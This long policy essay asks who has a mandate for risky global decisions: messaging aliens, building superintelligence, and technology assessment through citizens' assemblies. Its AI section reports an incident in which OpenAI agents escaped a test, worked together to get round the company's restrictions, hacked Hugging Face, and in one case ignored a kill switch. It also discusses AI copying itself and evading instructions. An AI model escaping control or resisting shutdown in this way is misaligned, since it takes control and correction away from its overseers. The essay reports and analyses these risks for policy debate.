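Sending a message to another star takes only one large radio dish and a few minutes, whereas cooling the planet would take a fleet of aircraft. The message will probably affect nobody, but if a hostile civilization received it, the response could endanger everyone alive when it arrived.

Most astronomers involved in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) only listen for signals, which reveals nothing about the listener. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means transmitting signals in the hope that someone will receive them. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev coined the term in 2006.

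Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so nothing sent later can overtake them. A sender can stop transmitting, but the signals already sent will keep going. A reply cannot travel faster than light either, so it will arrive no sooner than twice the message's travel time after the message was sent.

### Who approved the transmissions

On 16 November 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send 1,679 binary digits that form a simple picture, including a human figure and the solar system. They aimed at M13, a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away, so no reply can arrive for about 50,000 years. They chose M13 because it was large and happened to be in view during a ceremony marking the telescope's renovation.

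Frank Drake, who directed the centre that ran the observatory, designed the message with colleagues. Cornell University operated the telescope for the US National Science Foundation. There is no sign that anyone consulted an international body. According to Zaitsev's *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle responded by publicly proposing a ban on such messages.

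In October 2017, METI International, a non-profit founded by the psychologist Douglas Vakoch, sent a lesson in mathematics and science to Luyten's Star. The star is just over 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s, within the lifetime of most people alive in 2017. The organization worked with a Barcelona music festival and used a transmitter in Norway owned by EISCAT, a research association funded by several countries. The senders and EISCAT made the decision between them.

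Other senders have had even less claim to represent humanity. In 2008 a snack company used an EISCAT transmitter to beam an advertisement into space. In 2013 Lone Signal, a crowdfunded company, began sending short messages from the public to a star 17.6 light years away.

### Declarations without legal force

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, wrote the best-known rules on the subject. Its *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) states that nobody should respond to a detected signal until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place, but leaves the procedure for these consultations to a later agreement.

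The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics proposed a procedure in the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). The United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space would seek a consensus, and the General Assembly would consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it before transmission. States would not send messages before these consultations or cooperate with anyone who broke the rules.

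In a position paper, *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, the academy argued that sending messages before detecting a signal raises essentially the same question as replying to one. In 1996 it sent the paper to the 63 governments on the UN committee, but predicted that UN bodies would probably pay little attention until someone detected a signal. The proposed procedure never got beyond a draft.

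The academy revised its rules in 2010 and again in June 2026. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) describe a disagreement over the section on replies in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*. Their October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 version, and their August 2025 draft offered a weaker alternative for discussion. Under the final *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), researchers should cooperate with consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, and should send no reply until those consultations are finished. As in 1989, the academy left the procedure to a separate agreement.

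A footnote in the update excludes METI before a confirmed detection. If astronomers detected a signal from Luyten's Star, the academy would expect them to wait before replying, but its declaration does not cover people who transmit to the star without having detected anything. Replying may be riskier in one way, since someone is known to be there. But an unprompted sender knows even less about who might receive the message.

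The rules also do not bind anyone who replies, because they have no legal standing to forbid anything, as Cooper (2026) notes in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*. Garrett and colleagues also chose not to ask institutions to sign the declaration, preferring to treat it as the shared responsibility of SETI researchers.

In announcing the revision, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said that the decision to reply belongs to all of humanity and that more than 350 researchers and practitioners had been involved. Garrett and colleagues report that they invited comments from more than 350 people and received 30 responses to the main questionnaire. About 15 percent of the committee's members had taken part in an earlier round. This consultation may be enough for a professional code, but it does not give the committee authority to speak for anyone else. Michael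 Garrett, the committee's chair, told Cooper that scientists are no better placed than other people to decide what should follow a detection.

In February 2015 a group of scientists and others, including the physicist and novelist David Brin and the businessman Elon Musk, called for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sent unprompted messages to extraterrestrial civilizations. They argued in a published statement that nobody can predict how such a civilization would react. The statement had no legal force, and METI International sent its message less than three years later.

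### Unknown intentions and the cost of silence

Opponents of METI argue that a civilization able to respond would probably be much older than ours and could be far more powerful, though they do not claim to know that extraterrestrials are dangerous. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), by John Billingham and James Benford, cites Stephen Hawking's warnings about such a civilization. Others point out that on Earth, contact with technologically stronger societies has often destroyed weaker ones. That history is weak evidence about beings who may have nothing in common with humans and would have to cross interstellar space to do physical harm.

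Brin and John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, also object to the lack of consent. Gertz regards METI as unauthorized diplomacy, and in 2023 he proposed a treaty on relations with extraterrestrial intelligence. Their objection would apply even if the recipients were friendly, because it concerns whether a small organization has the right to introduce humanity to them.

Supporters of transmitting reply that silence also has drawbacks. Vakoch has suggested that humanity could miss advice that would help it survive. Zaitsev argued that if every civilization listens and none transmits, searching for signals makes no sense. Some civilizations might be waiting for others to make contact first.

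Zaitsev's argument shows that someone has to transmit, but not that humans should go first. People have had radio for little more than a century, so any civilization they contacted would probably be older and better able to judge the risk. His argument also fits poorly with another that supporters use, that Earth's ordinary radio leakage has already revealed our presence. If others can find us by our leakage, we could find them by theirs, and listening would make sense even if nobody sent messages.

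### How far Earth's signals reach

A watcher can detect a signal from further away if the transmitter is powerful, concentrates its beam on a small part of the sky and puts its energy into a narrow range of frequencies. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, compared sources on this basis, assuming a receiver with an area of one square kilometre. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, instead asked how far away the best radio telescopes that people have or are building could detect Earth.

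| Source | Range in light years, Haqq-Misra and colleagues | Range in light years, Sheikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids | 200,000 | 12,000 |
| Signals to distant spacecraft | Not given | 65 |
| Carrier wave of a television station | 50 | Not given |
| Mobile phone networks | 0.03 (including broadband television signals) | 4 |
| Lone Signal's message, from the antenna then proposed | 1.5 | Not given |

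The estimates differ partly because the first is based on a receiver with about 30 times the collecting area, while the second allows an hour of observation. In both, planetary radar is far more detectable than everyday communications.

Observers with telescopes like ours would narrowly fail to detect Earth's phone networks even from the nearest star after the Sun, 4.2 light years away. Television is easier to detect because its carrier wave, a steady tone that accompanies the picture signal, has a very narrow range of frequencies. An observer could detect the transmitter without being able to see the programme. Powerful television transmissions are no longer a major part of Earth's leakage, according to *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023). But broadcasts from before 1976 have already passed every star within 50 light years, so any observers there with a large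 enough receiver may know about us.

Planetary radar reaches much further, but only in narrow beams. With the antenna gain that Haqq-Misra and colleagues give for Arecibo, a beam covers about a hundred-millionth of the sky. Roughly 15,000 stars lie within 100 light years, so a beam pointed at random has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of hitting one of them. Astronomers first used planetary radar in the early 1960s, so no beam has gone much more than 65 light years.

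The leakage argument is therefore much more convincing for weak messages than for strong ones. A watcher at the target of Lone Signal's message would have needed a receiver of almost 140 square kilometres to pick it up. Anyone with equipment that good could detect far stronger signals from Earth, provided a beam was pointed at them. A powerful transmission aimed at a nearby star is different because radar would probably have missed that star. Haqq-Misra and colleagues similarly concluded that weak messages should continue, but that the outcome of sending messages more detectable than leakage is highly uncertain. Lone Signal paid for their research, though they state that the company did not influence it.

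Astronomers also have a good reason to accept the risk from radar, since it helps them track asteroids that might hit Earth. Someone who accepts that risk for that reason can still object to taking another one to communicate with extraterrestrials.

### When nobody can estimate the harm

Haqq-Misra and colleagues express the value of a message in a formula, which in simplified form is:

*U* = *pM* + *B* − *C*

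*p* is the probability that someone detects the message, *M* is the average value to humanity of what follows, *B* is the value of side benefits such as public education, and *C* is the cost. *M* is negative if contact would be bad on balance. They did not try to estimate *p* or *M*, because nobody has observed an extraterrestrial civilization.

The expected harm or benefit of sending a message depends on guesses about how its recipients would respond. One of Drake's estimates was that the galaxy contains 10,000 detectable civilizations. If it has 100 billion stars, the chance that a given star hosts one is about 1 in 10 million. Suppose the inhabitants would certainly detect a message and there was a 1 percent chance that they would then kill all 8 billion people on Earth. Sending it to one star would cause 8 expected deaths. If there were also a 2 percent chance that their advice would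 save 8 billion people from another disaster, the message would instead save an expected 8 lives on balance. These percentages are invented, and no evidence favours either scenario.

Jacob Haqq-Misra argued in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) that whether contact would help or harm humanity is undecidable. He compared the question to a problem in computer science that no general procedure can solve, and concluded that the need for more information cannot by itself justify a ban on METI. People could assume that contact would be harmful or that it would be beneficial, but he proposed a neutral course of both listening and transmitting until one of them succeeds.

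His argument is a good reason not to adopt a moratorium that ends only when someone proves METI safe. But evidence can make harm seem more or less likely without settling the question. Telescopes may find signs of life or industry on planets around nearby stars, or show that a proposed target has no habitable planet. Transmitting in the meantime also carries a risk, because a successful message could reveal us to a hostile civilization.

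Waiting for such evidence would do little harm. The earliest possible reply to the Arecibo message would take 50,000 years, so sending it 50 years later would have lengthened the wait by 0.1 percent. Postponing the message to Luyten's Star for a decade would have delayed any reply from about 2042 to about 2052. Advice from extraterrestrials might be valuable, but an answer from even the nearest star would take more than eight years, so nobody could count on it in an urgent crisis. The precautionary principle is therefore easier to apply here than to malaria, where people die during the delay. It supports postponing powerful transmissions, perhaps for a fixed period, more clearly than it supports banning them forever.

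### What speaking for Earth would require

A UN resolution is the most practical way to authorize a message on humanity's behalf, but it would represent humanity imperfectly. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote, the same as India, and many governments are not elected. A resolution would still show that most governments had considered and accepted the message, which no sender has been able to claim.

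A worldwide vote would give people a more direct say in whether to transmit. It could show how much risk they were willing to take, but not whether transmitting was safe. If voters were no more accurate than a coin toss, even a unanimous result would not be evidence about extraterrestrials. People alive when a reply arrived might also disagree with the voters about how much risk was acceptable. A reply from M13 would arrive more than 1,500 generations after the message was sent.

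The most permissive view is that freedom of speech allows anyone to transmit, provided they speak only for themselves. This condition answers the complaint that senders claim to represent humanity. But it does not reduce the risk to everyone else, because a personal message would still reveal Earth's location to a hostile recipient. Inviting the public to write the messages, as Lone Signal did, does not solve this problem either, because the contributors cannot consent for people who would rather stay silent.

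Governments should be reluctant to punish speech over a danger nobody can demonstrate, but they do not have to supply the transmitter. Publicly funded observatories could refuse to send powerful messages until the senders had published the text and international consultations had taken place. People would remain free to say whatever they liked by other means. A wealthy sender could still build a private dish or find a more willing country, so the unilateralist's curse would remain. But few dishes are powerful enough to matter, and their owners could adopt this rule without waiting for a treaty.

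## Building and releasing transformative AI

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, just as only a few observatories can send a powerful message to the stars, but the companies have far more to gain by going ahead. Several of them say they intend to build superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Superintelligence would probably be transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, but weaker systems might be transformative too.

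Building and releasing transformative AI involves several decisions, though people often talk about it as one. A company may train a more capable system, publish its weights, or let AI direct research into its successors. Governments and businesses may hand their own work over to AI. Different people make these decisions, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

### Four separate decisions

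A company that trains a new system can usually delete it. It loses that option if someone steals the weights, rivals learn from its work how to build their own, or the system escapes the company's control. In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet and worked together to get round the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch", so somebody had to stop it by hand.

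People regained control, but a more capable system might have been harder to stop. Testing an AI system is a small step only if the system stays contained, and the same is true of a trial release of an organism.

Company executives decide what to train, and outsiders can do little to stop them beforehand. As of November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A later executive order ruled out mandatory licences for new models, The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

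Publishing a model's weights becomes irreversible almost immediately, because anyone can copy the file and train the safeguards out of it. The company makes this decision alone. The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the EU market, but that would not retrieve the copies on other people's computers. A company can instead run the model on its own servers first, where it can watch how people use it and switch it off. Withholding the weights prevents competitors from building on the model and outside researchers from studying it as thoroughly, but the company can reverse that decision by publishing them later.

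A company may hand the direction of its AI research to AI gradually, without ever making a single decision to do so. According to CBS News, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was helping to write 90 percent of the company's code by November 2025. Managers could next let AI choose the experiments and judge the results, until each system was built mostly by the one before it. Later systems might then inherit a flaw that nobody understood the work well enough to notice.

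Development may also become too fast for inspectors. If they need three months to examine each new system, they can keep up with a company that produces one every six months. But if automated research allows the company to produce one every month, they will have examined four of its twelve new systems after a year.

A company can stop automated research by switching off its computers, as long as the systems have not copied themselves elsewhere. A government could do the same if it had the legal power. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal to let a British minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, though the order would not apply abroad.

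Handing institutions over to AI would be a form of lock-in. Suppose a tax office replaces 1,000 inspectors with an AI system. It could rehire most of them after a year, but after twenty years many would have retired, nobody would have trained replacements, and other departments would have built their own systems around the new one. Each manager decides about only one office, so a country could come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. Voters could still slowly reverse this dependence, unless the systems could evade their instructions.

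Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The newsletter Obsolete distinguishes between people choosing to hand specific decisions to machines and a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone.

Training a system and publishing its weights are identifiable acts, so a law can require permission for them. The other two decisions happen gradually, so legislators would have to set limits in advance. For example, they could require outside inspection of each system before it helped design the next, and require public offices to keep enough trained staff to take over.

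### The demand for a mandate

In the CBS interview, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). The exchange circulated again a year later, and some commentators mistook it for new.

A month before the interview, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, had published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there was "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President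 Obama.

Scientific consensus would guard against a mistake, and public support would address the complaint that a few people are imposing a risk on everyone else. But the signatories defined neither condition. A broad consensus could mean 60 percent of researchers or 95 percent, and the public could mean Americans or everyone on Earth.

Such a ban could in principle end if scientists showed that a superintelligence can be controlled, but they may be unable to show this without building one, and then the ban would never end. They can study weaker systems, just as they can study small volcanic eruptions before trying to dim the sun, but a more capable system might behave differently.

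### Bills, an accord and company promises

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. It would also restrict work leading up to such systems, create criminal offences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

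Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that the government was considering narrower measures against threats to national security.

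The government does have a mandate for something less than a ban. Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Sobel complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that ministers had not introduced a bill more than a year after the election. Parliament has the authority to ban superintelligence, but it can't claim that voters asked for a ban.

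In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and in the House the next day, and both versions were still in committee in early November, according to The Standard. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

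The two bills define superintelligence differently. Sobel's bill covers systems that threaten human authority. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, also covers any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might include systems already on sale, which companies can still switch off. Officials can measure training operations more easily than intelligence, but the right limit on operations will change. If the computing needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 10^24 in two years. The House bill therefore lets the head of the department adjust the limit annually.

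Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and that some want to make the ban a priority. The present bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. If the president vetoed the ban, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. That requirement would make it harder to stop companies from taking an irreversible step, whereas supermajority rules usually make new steps harder to take.

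Landes also points out that Congress could repeal the ban, even though its sponsors call it permanent. A later majority could therefore allow superintelligence, but if companies built one and it escaped control, Congress could not remove it by passing a law.

Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September he signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, and the companies still decide what to build.

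Companies can also withdraw their promises. According to Sanders's office, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic has since lobbied for a law that would give outsiders some power to stop it. Independent evaluators would report serious dangers to the Department of Commerce, which could ask a federal judge to block a model's release, according to Tom's Hardware. The danger would have to involve at least a billion dollars in damage, or death or injury to more than 50 people. The law could be a useful check on publishing weights but a weaker one on training, because a system can escape before anyone applies to release it.

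### Arguments against putting it to the public

The conservative site Townhall argues that people already have a say in AI because they choose whether to buy it. On this view, companies lose customers when they take bad risks and gain them when they build something useful.

Market pressure is a good check on the makers of most products, but customers consider mainly what a product does for them. A business that saves 10,000 dollars a year by using an AI model has no reason to stop because its payments might finance a system that endangers people elsewhere. Those people cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy the model. Market pressure also comes only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

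Townhall adds that voters would block useful inventions, because they find dangers easier to imagine than benefits. There is some evidence for this. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in November 2026, and that about 33 measures restricting them passed. But voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, which they are in a good position to judge, so the votes are weak evidence of how people would decide on superintelligence.

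A ban on superintelligence would also allow most useful AI, if legislators defined superintelligence narrowly enough. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wants AI development to continue for science, defence and economic competitiveness. Miotti founded ControlAI and is arguing for its bill, but the distinction between superintelligence and other AI is reasonable.

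Townhall separates legitimacy from competence and concludes that the public should decide democratically who holds power and how far that power reaches, but not what people invent. However, if superintelligence could overpower governments, deciding whether to build it would also be deciding who holds power, so the same principle supports giving the public a say.

Another objection is that delay would lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence might extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Building it would then raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42.

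That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and leaves out the option of building it later. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. Each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save lives if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough. If nobody learned how to make superintelligence safer during the delay, more people would die and the risk would stay the same.

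Bostrom's fuller models often favour reaching the ability to build superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He deliberately considers only people already alive. Including later generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct, would favour more caution. Even if he is right about the odds, whoever takes the risk would still need the consent of the people exposed to it, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate.

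Perhaps the most common objection is that rivals will build superintelligence if responsible companies do not. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, broadcast in September 2026, Amodei said that a ban would sacrifice medical cures and let authoritarian countries get ahead, although he wanted development to slow down.

Suppose a careful company has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a careless rival has a 20 percent chance. If the careful company holds back and there is a 40 percent chance that the rival builds one anyway, the risk is 8 percent, so holding back is safer. If the rival is certain to build one, holding back raises the risk to 20 percent. But going first helps only if it stops the rival. If both build one and their chances of losing control are independent, the risk is 28 percent, which is higher than if only the rival builds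 one.

These figures leave out the possibility that an authoritarian government keeps control of its superintelligence and uses it to dominate everyone else. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that this is unrealistic because nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so it would endanger whichever country built it. If he is right, no country can win the race. If superintelligence can be controlled, Amodei's fear is reasonable, and so is the fear that his own government or company might misuse it. Some critics, such as the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, deny that superintelligence is coming and worry only about the people who control AI.

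A treaty would deal with rivals better than restraint by one country. Miotti proposes that countries that ban superintelligence at home make agreements with others, enforced by controlling the advanced chips needed for training. Inspectors can find large data centres more easily than a smuggled virus, though enforcement would become harder if training needed less computing power. The race argument is therefore a reason to decide jointly, but it does not give any company the right to decide for everyone.

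### Whether to build it and how it should behave

Companies have been more willing to consult the public about how their systems should behave. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained an experimental model on the ones that had broad support.

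In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the public should have more than an advisory role, and that even good principles lack legitimacy if a company writes them alone. He proposes that citizens help write the principles and that "AI courts" decide how they apply in particular cases. Citizens could then see who made the rules and challenge how companies applied them.

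This would give people real influence over decisions such as what medical advice an AI may give or how it should discuss politics. Ordinary majorities are probably enough for such rules, because a company can retrain the model if people change their minds. Deciding who should vote is harder, because people in many countries use Claude and 1,000 Americans cannot represent them.

Obsolete dismisses such consultations as disguised "market research", because the companies choose whether to use the results and never ask whether they should build the technology. This fairly describes the 2023 exercise, which could not have led to a decision to stop. But a company cannot hold a vote that binds its competitors, so governments should decide whether to build the technology.

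The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a citizens' council, which could involve ordinary people more regularly in decisions about AI. The council would answer the complaint made in Obsolete only if its members could consider whether to build a system, and if someone with the power to stop the company had to act on their conclusion or explain why not.

How an AI system behaves can also affect whether people can reverse the decision to build it. A rule that AI must accept being switched off, or must not design its successor without permission, helps keep later choices open. The public therefore has a stronger claim to decide those rules than to decide Claude's tone of voice. But such a rule is no substitute for permission to build, because the system may not follow it.

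Amodei has suggested that representative governments could contribute to Claude's constitution. According to Obsolete, he added in a February 2026 interview that he would not do this yet because legislatures are slow. He told CBS in September that he could accept some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments, but that it would take years to set up. He has also written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as the following year. On his timetable, companies would make the most important decision before governments gained a say.

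### Polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that 64 percent agreed with the call for a prohibition and 5 percent supported the status quo. The survey's wording differed slightly from the Statement's. The 64 percent thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never develop it. The survey described the status quo as fast development without regulation, which may have sounded less attractive than "current policy" would have.

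The figure combines people who would accept superintelligence after enough proof with people who would always refuse it, and neither answer mentions public consent. The institute also campaigns for a ban. Even so, a gap of 59 percentage points is too large for the wording alone to explain.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asked 5,023 American adults the broader question of how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. People may have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. But the answers are consistent with the institute's finding that few Americans want companies to go faster.

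Polls such as these make it hard for companies to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to what they are doing. But the polls cannot authorize a ban, because the respondents answered in a few minutes without hearing the arguments, and nobody had given them the right to decide for other people. Americans are only about 4 percent of the people whom a superintelligence would affect. Even if 64 percent had supported building superintelligence, a company would still have needed permission from someone entitled to give it. A legislature could reasonably treat the results as a reason to hold hearings and a vote.

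## Technology assessment and global citizens' assemblies

Americans who answer a poll on superintelligence are judging something that does not yet exist. If they wait until they can see what it does, it may be too late to refuse it. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), arguing that a technology is easy to change only while people know little about its effects.

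Leaded petrol followed this pattern. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Some doctors objected at once, but nobody could show that small amounts of lead in the air harmed the public. By the time researchers had good evidence of harm, in the 1970s, carmakers and refiners had designed their engines and plants for leaded fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

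Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could notice early and correct easily, because he doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. For example, an electricity company that cannot predict demand might build several small power stations, one at a time, instead of a huge one that takes ten years to build. By the same reasoning, a health ministry should prefer mosquitoes whose genetic modification fades away to mosquitoes that spread it indefinitely. But if only the self-spreading kind would work, the ministry has to decide before releasing them, when it knows least about their effects.

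### Advice for legislators and questions from the public

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the likely effects of technologies before legislators voted on them. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The staff wrote roughly 750 reports on subjects such as acid rain, lie detectors and missile defence. The reports explained what each policy would probably do but did not recommend one, which helped the office keep the trust of both parties. A major study could take two years, and critics complained that some arrived too late to be useful. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off the office's funding of about 22 million dollars a year.

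The office helped people already in authority make fewer mistakes, but it gave the public little say in what to study. In 1987 Denmark's new Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, held a "consensus conference" on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. The name came from American conferences at which doctors tried to agree on medical treatments, but the Danish version used ordinary citizens instead of doctors.

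A Danish panel usually had about 14 members. They spent two weekends learning about the subject, wrote the questions and helped choose the experts to answer them. They then questioned the experts in public for several days and wrote a report. The lay people on the Cambridge review board had also judged a scientific dispute, but the city manager had told them what to consider, whereas a Danish panel could ask whether anyone needed the technology.

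After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a research programme. Parliament did not have to follow the panel, whose 14 volunteers could not claim to represent Denmark's five million people. The conferences gave the public some control over the questions but left the decisions to politicians whom voters could remove.

In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, explained why control over the questions matters. She thought governments relied too heavily on risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which work best for dangers that people already know how to measure. She wanted them to consider four further questions, which would apply to gene-drive mosquitoes as follows:

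- **Framing:** What is the problem? If it is mosquitoes, a gene drive may be the answer. If it is that poor families cannot get treatment, clinics may be better.
- **Vulnerability:** Who is likely to be hurt, and why? Two villages with equal exposure to the mosquitoes may differ greatly in their ability to cope if a fishery fails.
- **Distribution:** Who will gain and who will lose? A developer may gain funding and prestige, while farmers bear any ecological damage.
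- **Learning:** How will people find out what went wrong, and will they agree on the cause?

These questions reveal disagreements that a single risk estimate would hide, but they do not determine who should resolve them. A Danish panel could advise Denmark's parliament, but there is no world parliament to advise about a technology that affects the whole world.

### How the 2021 Global Assembly worked

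In 2021 several civil society organizations held a global citizens' assembly on how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The organizers tried to make this one a small version of the world's population. They acknowledge in their summary, Global Assembly (2022), that no international institution had asked for it.

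A computer program first picked 100 points on the map at random, with populous areas more likely to be chosen. China and India each got 18 points and the United States got five. The points fell in 49 countries, but none were in Haiti or the Pacific islands, which climate change threatens severely.

The organizers then found a community organization near each point to recruit four to six possible members from within 200 kilometres. This produced a pool of 675 people. A second lottery picked one person for each point so that the whole group resembled the world's population in sex, age, education and opinion on climate change.

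Recruiters for the Global Assembly were not supposed to know the candidates personally. But *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by academic researchers, reports that some members described their recruiters as friends or colleagues. Covid restrictions had ruled out knocking on doors in many places, and a recruiter in Latin America thought approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous. People with connections to community organizations therefore had a better chance of being selected than their neighbours.

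A committee of nine experts chose the question and advised on the speakers and an information booklet. Assembly members watched recorded talks, so they had little opportunity to question the speakers. They then met online in groups of about five, each with a facilitator who was supposed to guide the discussion without influencing it.

The groups worked in English, and interpreters translated for members who did not speak it, but the quality of interpretation varied. A member from East Asia told the evaluators that the interpreter could not "fully express my ideas and emotion", and several others felt that English speakers dominated. Taking part was also harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

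Between October and December the members spent 68 hours in these meetings. They approved a first version of a declaration clause by clause, presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and voted on a final version in December. They wanted governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, with more responsibility for the countries and companies that had contributed most to climate change. They also called for a universal human right to a healthy environment, laws against the destruction of nature, climate education in schools, and support for poorer people as the world changes its sources of energy.

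Of the planned 100 members, 99 joined and 98 stayed to the end. The organizers raised $972,535 that year, or nearly $10,000 per member, though part of the money paid for other activities.

### Changes of mind and effects on policy

The share of members who were "very interested" in the climate and ecological crisis rose from 53 to 69 percent, according to the organizers, and the share with little or no interest in politics fell from 49 to 29 percent. The Glasgow conference was in the news at the same time, so the assembly may not have caused all of these changes.

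It is harder to tell whether members changed their minds about the issue itself. About a third had said beforehand that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the group discussions. The evidence may have persuaded the doubters, or they may have kept quiet. The researchers also found no deep criticism of capitalism and little discussion of how to adapt to a warmer climate. Many members thought of the facilitators as teachers and treated the experts' talks as the most important source of knowledge.

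If one committee briefs all 100 members of a citizens' assembly on a dangerous technology, their agreement may be worth little more than the committee's judgment. The same problem can arise when voters all rely on one safety study. Assembly members need to hear experts who disagree and be able to question them.

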